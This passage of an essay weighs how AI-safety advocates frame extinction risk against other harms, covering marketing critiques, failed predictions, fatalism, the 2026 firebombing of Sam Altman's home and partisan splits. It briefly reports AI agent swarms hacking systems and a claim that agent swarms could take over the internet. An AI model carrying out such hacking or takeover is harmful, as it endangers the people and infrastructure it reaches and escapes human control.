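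A practical test is to imagine the father learning her full view and ask whether he would feel misled. He probably would if she had claimed a motive she didn't have, but probably not if she had only saved extinction for the end. If she never mentioned extinction, the case is harder, and it helps to ask whether he would still have signed the petition had he known her view. He might not mind if he wants independent testing for his children's sake and the petition asks for nothing else, but he has a right to be annoyed if she plans to use it to argue for a halt.

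Some people who lead with extinction would also fail this test, such as a campaigner who mainly wants to break up large technology companies but talks about extinction because it gets into the newspapers.

An advocate can usually avoid misleading people by adding, if it is true, something like "My own biggest fear is what later systems could do, but I'd want this law even if I'm wrong about that." No published experiment appears to have measured how many signatures she would lose by saying this.

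### Does a warning advertise the product?

One problem with candour about extinction is that it can sound like boasting. In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026) argues that a warning can be sincere and still help to sell AI. OpenAI and Anthropic hope to sell shares to the public at enormous valuations, so they need investors to believe that the technology is very powerful. He jokes that if AI can wipe out civilisation, it can surely handle some emails. He thinks the warnings from Coxon and Amodei are part of the sales pitch, "intentional or not". Philip Ball similarly complains in Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* that enthusiasts and doomsayers both end up proclaiming AI's awesome power.

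The blogger Scott Alexander gives the fullest reply in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026). He points out that company leaders were giving these warnings before they had companies, and that experts with no stake in the companies are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, most of them academics, who had presented papers at major AI conferences. Over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power.

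This is a good answer to people who think the warnings are a trick, but it doesn't answer Serazio, who says the motive makes no difference. Big Technology's *It’s Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* comes closer because it considers the warnings' effects. Politicians have responded by calling for hearings and pauses, which could hurt revenue and make it harder for both companies to sell shares, the opposite of what marketing is meant to do. But neither side has evidence of how the warnings affect buyers. A researcher could test this by showing each manager either a warning about extinction, a warning about unreliable software or no warning, and then asking what they would pay for an AI system.

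Serazio's joke also depends on the inference that a dangerous product must be powerful and therefore appealing. Readers may well make that inference, but it is a bad one. A dog that bites its owner is strong, but nobody would advertise it that way. Advocates can discourage the inference by stressing that the companies can't reliably control what they are selling. The warning is most useful to a company when it concludes that a responsible developer needs to build the technology first.

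That last worry has some precedent. The clearest case is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 bestseller *Superintelligence*, which warned of extinction but helped to speed up the race to build superintelligence. According to Transformer, the book was part of the reason for OpenAI's founding. Daniel Filan, a researcher at METR, compares this to people deeply worried about climate change founding the three biggest oil companies. The readers involved were wealthy technologists, though, and voters can't respond to a warning by starting an AI laboratory.

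### Sincere but wrong

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think the warnings are sincere rather than marketing, but that the people giving them are mistaken and bad for AI safety.

Narayanan and Kapoor concede that governments neglect catastrophic risks, for reasons unrelated to AI. In 2019 an international panel estimated that adequate preparation for pandemics would cost most countries one or two dollars per person a year. Governments didn't spend it, and even after Covid they provided only a fraction of what was needed. Narayanan and Kapoor think cybersecurity is in a worse state, because hardly anyone in the field studies how a chain of failures might bring down most of the internet. They find Amodei's claim that swarms of agents could take over the entire internet somewhat exaggerated but worth investigating.

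Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI worsens existing dangers, such as engineered pandemics, and that society should strengthen its defences against them. They object to treating these dangers as problems to solve mainly by making AI models behave safely. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, warned that drastic measures designed for superintelligence would make matters worse if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology. Restricting powerful AI to a few companies, for example, would concentrate power and leave everyone dependent on those companies' security.

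They complain that the messages draw attention to the wrong thing. The summer's hacks by agent swarms got a few headlines, and Coxon's prediction got far more. This doesn't surprise them, since hacks are in the news every day and these did no known harm to ordinary people, whereas everyone reacts to the idea of dying. But they think the press gave more coverage to the less well-grounded concern.

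Whether these warnings mislead people depends largely on whether *AI as Normal Technology* is right about AI, and studies of messaging can't settle that. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes its claims that advanced AI will spread slowly, that AI progress has strict speed limits, and that people can control AI without first giving it the right goals. If those claims are wrong, stronger defences may not be enough, and the warnings are useful.

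The claim about attention is easier to judge, and their own account partly undermines it. Coxon can't have displaced front-page coverage of the agent hacks, because by their account there was hardly any. He mentioned the Hugging Face break-in himself, so many people may have first heard of it through him. But attention doesn't always lead to good policy. A minister newly frightened by superintelligence might fund a laboratory to study it and again put off the pandemic budget. Hoes and Gilardi's headline experiments measured opinions, so they can't rule this out.

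### When the date passes

Serazio begins his article with a rogue AI model, alarmed researchers and a call for a moratorium, then reveals that he is describing March 2023. He wants readers to conclude that they have heard it all before. This is a little unfair to the pause letter, which didn't predict a catastrophe within three years. But people who remember being frightened in 2023, and then saw no catastrophe, may not check what the letter said.

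Environmental campaigners have had this problem for decades. David Rode and Paul Fischbeck collected 79 predictions of climate catastrophe and found that the dates for 48 of them had passed by the end of 2020. Sceptics still bring up the biologist Paul Ehrlich's 1968 prediction that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. In Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, two longtime critics of environmental doomsaying likewise distrust precise-looking estimates of AI catastrophe, although they accept that AI agents can do terrible damage.

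The best evidence that false alarms are dangerous comes from tornado warnings. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared American counties and estimated in 2009 that tornadoes killed and injured more people where a larger share of earlier warnings had been false. Residents apparently learned to ignore warnings. The comparison with AI is loose, because people in those counties get many warnings and can see whether a tornado arrived.

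Advocates can reply that a warning about a possible disaster isn't false just because the disaster hasn't happened. Their position would be stronger if they clearly distinguished what could happen from what will happen. Coxon wrote that AI *could* kill everyone by the end of the decade. If the danger was real, that warning will have been reasonable even if no disaster has happened by 2031, but his critics will probably quote it as a failed prophecy. *AI 2027* has a date in its title, although Kokotajlo's own median estimate when it came out was 2028.

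Advocates would be safer making dated predictions about things people can check along the way, such as how long a task AI systems can complete, and saying in advance what would make them less worried. Such predictions make duller headlines, but advocates can point to the ones that come true.

### Giving up

A warning can also backfire by convincing people that nothing can be done. Someone who thinks AI will kill everyone whatever he does has no reason to write to his senator. In a cross-national study published in 2019, Adam Mayer and Keith Smith found that people who believed climate change was unstoppable were less likely to change their behaviour or be willing to pay to limit it. This is only a correlation, and people who don't want to pay may find it convenient to think the problem is hopeless.

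No published experiment seems to have tested whether warnings about extinction from AI make people fatalistic. Experiments on fear have generally found that frightening messages persuade, especially if they tell people what they can do, so making extinction sound certain is probably riskier than mentioning it. The title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is bleak, but it makes extinction conditional on someone building the AI. Sherman is right that the task is to persuade people "that they can make a difference".

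### The attack on Sam Altman's home

The most serious criticism of extinction messages is that they might lead someone to violence. In the early hours of April 10, 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house in San Francisco, setting fire to an outside gate but injuring nobody. Less than an hour later, a 20-year-old man from Texas went to OpenAI's headquarters, about three miles away. Authorities said he threatened to burn it down, and police arrested him there.

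The San Francisco District Attorney's *Texas Man Charged With Two Counts of Attempted Murder* (2026) sets out the state charges and alleges that the man travelled from Texas with a gun, a knife and a list of targets. He also faces federal charges. AP's *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s home pleads not guilty* (2026) reports that he denied the state charges in May. According to court filings, his writings described AI as a danger to humanity and warned of "impending extinction".

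His lawyer says he was suffering from acute psychosis. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that by July he was receiving treatment and had a diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion, which allows treatment instead of prosecution, though his lawyers were not asking for it. The judge set a preliminary hearing for August 19. The attacker may not have acted alone. *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that in June police were looking for a woman who had phoned the suspect's hotel on his behalf.

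His links to campaigners appear slight. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) says he joined its public Discord server, a chat forum, about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. None explicitly called for violence, but moderators found one ambiguous and warned him. He held no role and attended no events. He also joined the forum of Stop AI, a separate group that uses civil disobedience, and asked whether talking about violence would get him banned. Members told him it would, and he stopped posting. Both accounts come from the groups themselves, which have an interest in distancing themselves from him.

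PauseAI condemned the attack, as did the Future of Life Institute in *FLI CEO’s statement on the attack against Sam Altman’s home* (2026). Altman wrote that fear and anxiety about AI were justified but asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics", according to FOX LA's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO’s home*. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026) reports that some people in Silicon Valley accused AI's critics of inspiring political violence.

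In *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026), Weiss-Blatt says apocalyptic talk can radicalise anxious young people who are looking for a purpose, even if nobody calls for violence. She also points to November 2025, when OpenAI told its San Francisco staff to shelter in place because callers had told police that a Stop AI co-founder was threatening to murder people at the company's offices. Stop AI says it removed him that year. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, replies that it would be wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of campaign groups, and that ignoring people's concerns can itself cause resentment.

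Weiss-Blatt's argument requires only a few listeners to be dangerous. If ten million people hear that they are about to die and one in a million turns violent, there will be ten attackers. But the warnings caused those attacks only if the ten would otherwise have attacked nobody, and we can't tell from a single case what the man would have done if he had never heard of AI risk. It is especially hard to tell if his lawyer is right about the psychosis. Brooke Cannon and Lorraine Kramer studied a century of records from an American psychiatric hospital and found that patients' delusions tended to reflect the politics and technology of the day. A man who became ill in 2026 might well have fixated on AI, but on something else if he had become ill ten years earlier.

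The case doesn't show that the messages are safe either. To learn whether they raise the risk of violence, a researcher would have to compare rates of threats and attacks over time, or between people who had heard the warnings and similar people who hadn't. As a rough comparison, Transformer notes that decades of warnings about climate catastrophe haven't led to the attacks on oil executives one might expect if such messages reliably radicalised people. This is mildly reassuring, but climate change unfolds over generations, and someone who expects to die from AI within five years may feel more desperate.

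Leading with other harms wouldn't remove the danger of violence. Many of the people who cheered the attack on social media came from outside AI safety. Strangers had cheered in much the same way after a gunman killed the head of UnitedHealthcare in 2024, and their reaction didn't depend on believing the world was ending. A message about greedy billionaires ruining people's lives could also reach someone who is ready to attack them.

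PauseAI argues that organised, peaceful campaigning is the alternative to desperate individuals acting alone. That is plausible, but this case supports it no better than it supports Weiss-Blatt's argument, because the suspect had already found a peaceful organisation. His lawyer says he had also publicly advocated peaceful measures.

Advocates can be careful without settling whether these messages mislead or backfire. The Center for AI Safety parted ways with Sherman a little over two weeks after hiring him to lead its public engagement, when people found podcast clips in which he called burning down the AI laboratories the "proper reaction" to the race between them. Sherman said he regretted the wording and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut AI down. His explanation is plausible, but a frightened listener might have taken the sentence literally. Advocates who tell people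 they are in mortal danger should tell them at the same time what they can lawfully do about it.

### Exaggerating smaller harms

Advocates who avoid talking about extinction can still mislead people. Messages about environmental harm did best in Social Change Lab's trial, which gives campaigners a strong incentive to make AI's water use sound as bad as possible. In her 2025 book *Empire of AI*, the journalist Karen Hao wrote that a planned Google data centre in Chile could use more than a thousand times as much water as the surrounding town's residents. After the writer Andy Masley questioned the figure, Hao found that it came from an error in units and corrected it. Her mistake was honest, but campaigners repeated the number because it suited them.

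Advocates can misuse figures about children and mental health in the same way. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations containing explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With about 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people. About one American adult in twenty seriously considers suicide in a given year, so any product this popular will have many suicidal users. The estimate is still alarming because it shows how many people a bad answer could harm. But it doesn't measure how many people ChatGPT has harmed, so a campaigner would mislead the public by citing it as proof that ChatGPT endangers more than a million people a week.

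Predictions about jobs can also fail to come true on time. Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because within five years AI would read scans better than they could. Nine years later hospitals were still short of radiologists, and he admitted he had been wrong about the timing. Hinton is now one of the best-known people warning about extinction, so sceptics can easily cite this mistake in reply to warnings about either jobs or extinction.

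Even an accurate campaign can end in a law that misses the larger danger, as California's chatbot law mostly did.

### What happened to climate change

A cause can also become identified with one political party. In 1988 the Republican presidential candidate, George H. W. Bush, promised to fight the greenhouse effect. In 2001 about 60% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans told Gallup that global warming had already begun to have effects. The sociologists Aaron McCright and Riley Dunlap showed that by 2010 the figures were about 70% and 30%.

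Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula analysed decades of American news coverage and concluded that Republican voters had become more sceptical of climate change largely in reaction to prominent Democrats who called for action. People were also less willing to believe in the problem when they disliked the proposed solution. In a 2014 experiment, Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay gave people the same scientific statement about rising temperatures along with different solutions. When the solution was government regulation, 22% of Republicans accepted the forecast, compared with 55% when it was free-market innovation.

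American voters had not divided over AI in this way by 2025. In Pew's survey that June, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 45% and 31% in 2021. In Engagious' focus groups in the summer of 2026, conservatives and liberals supported the same six policies, though such groups are too small to show what each party's voters think nationally.

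In 2026, the signs of division are clearer among politicians. Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, and the Democrats Casar and Ansari have led the calls in Congress for a ban on superintelligence, while a Republican administration resists strict regulation. But some Republican candidates distanced themselves from the administration before the midterms, and Bannon and Beck still support a ban. To find out whether voters are following their leaders, pollsters would need to ask voters in both parties the same question before and after September 2026.

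Campaigns on proximate harms may be more exposed to this than campaigns on extinction, because voters already associate many of their remedies, such as higher taxes on companies or stronger unions, with one party. One reader of Transformer's essay warned that a movement that looks like another left-wing cause won't persuade a right-wing administration. He thought extinction and permanent unemployment could both alarm the populist right if described in its own language. But MIRI should also worry about Campbell and Kay's result, since many conservatives would dislike an international treaty at least as much as a carbon tax.

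Advocates can take the precaution of recruiting messengers from both parties early, but those messengers may later disown the message, as one did in the climate campaign. In 2008 the Republican Newt Gingrich appeared with the Democrat Nancy Pelosi in a television advertisement and agreed with her that the country had to act on climate change. In 2011, while running for the Republican presidential nomination, he called the advertisement probably the dumbest thing he had done in years.
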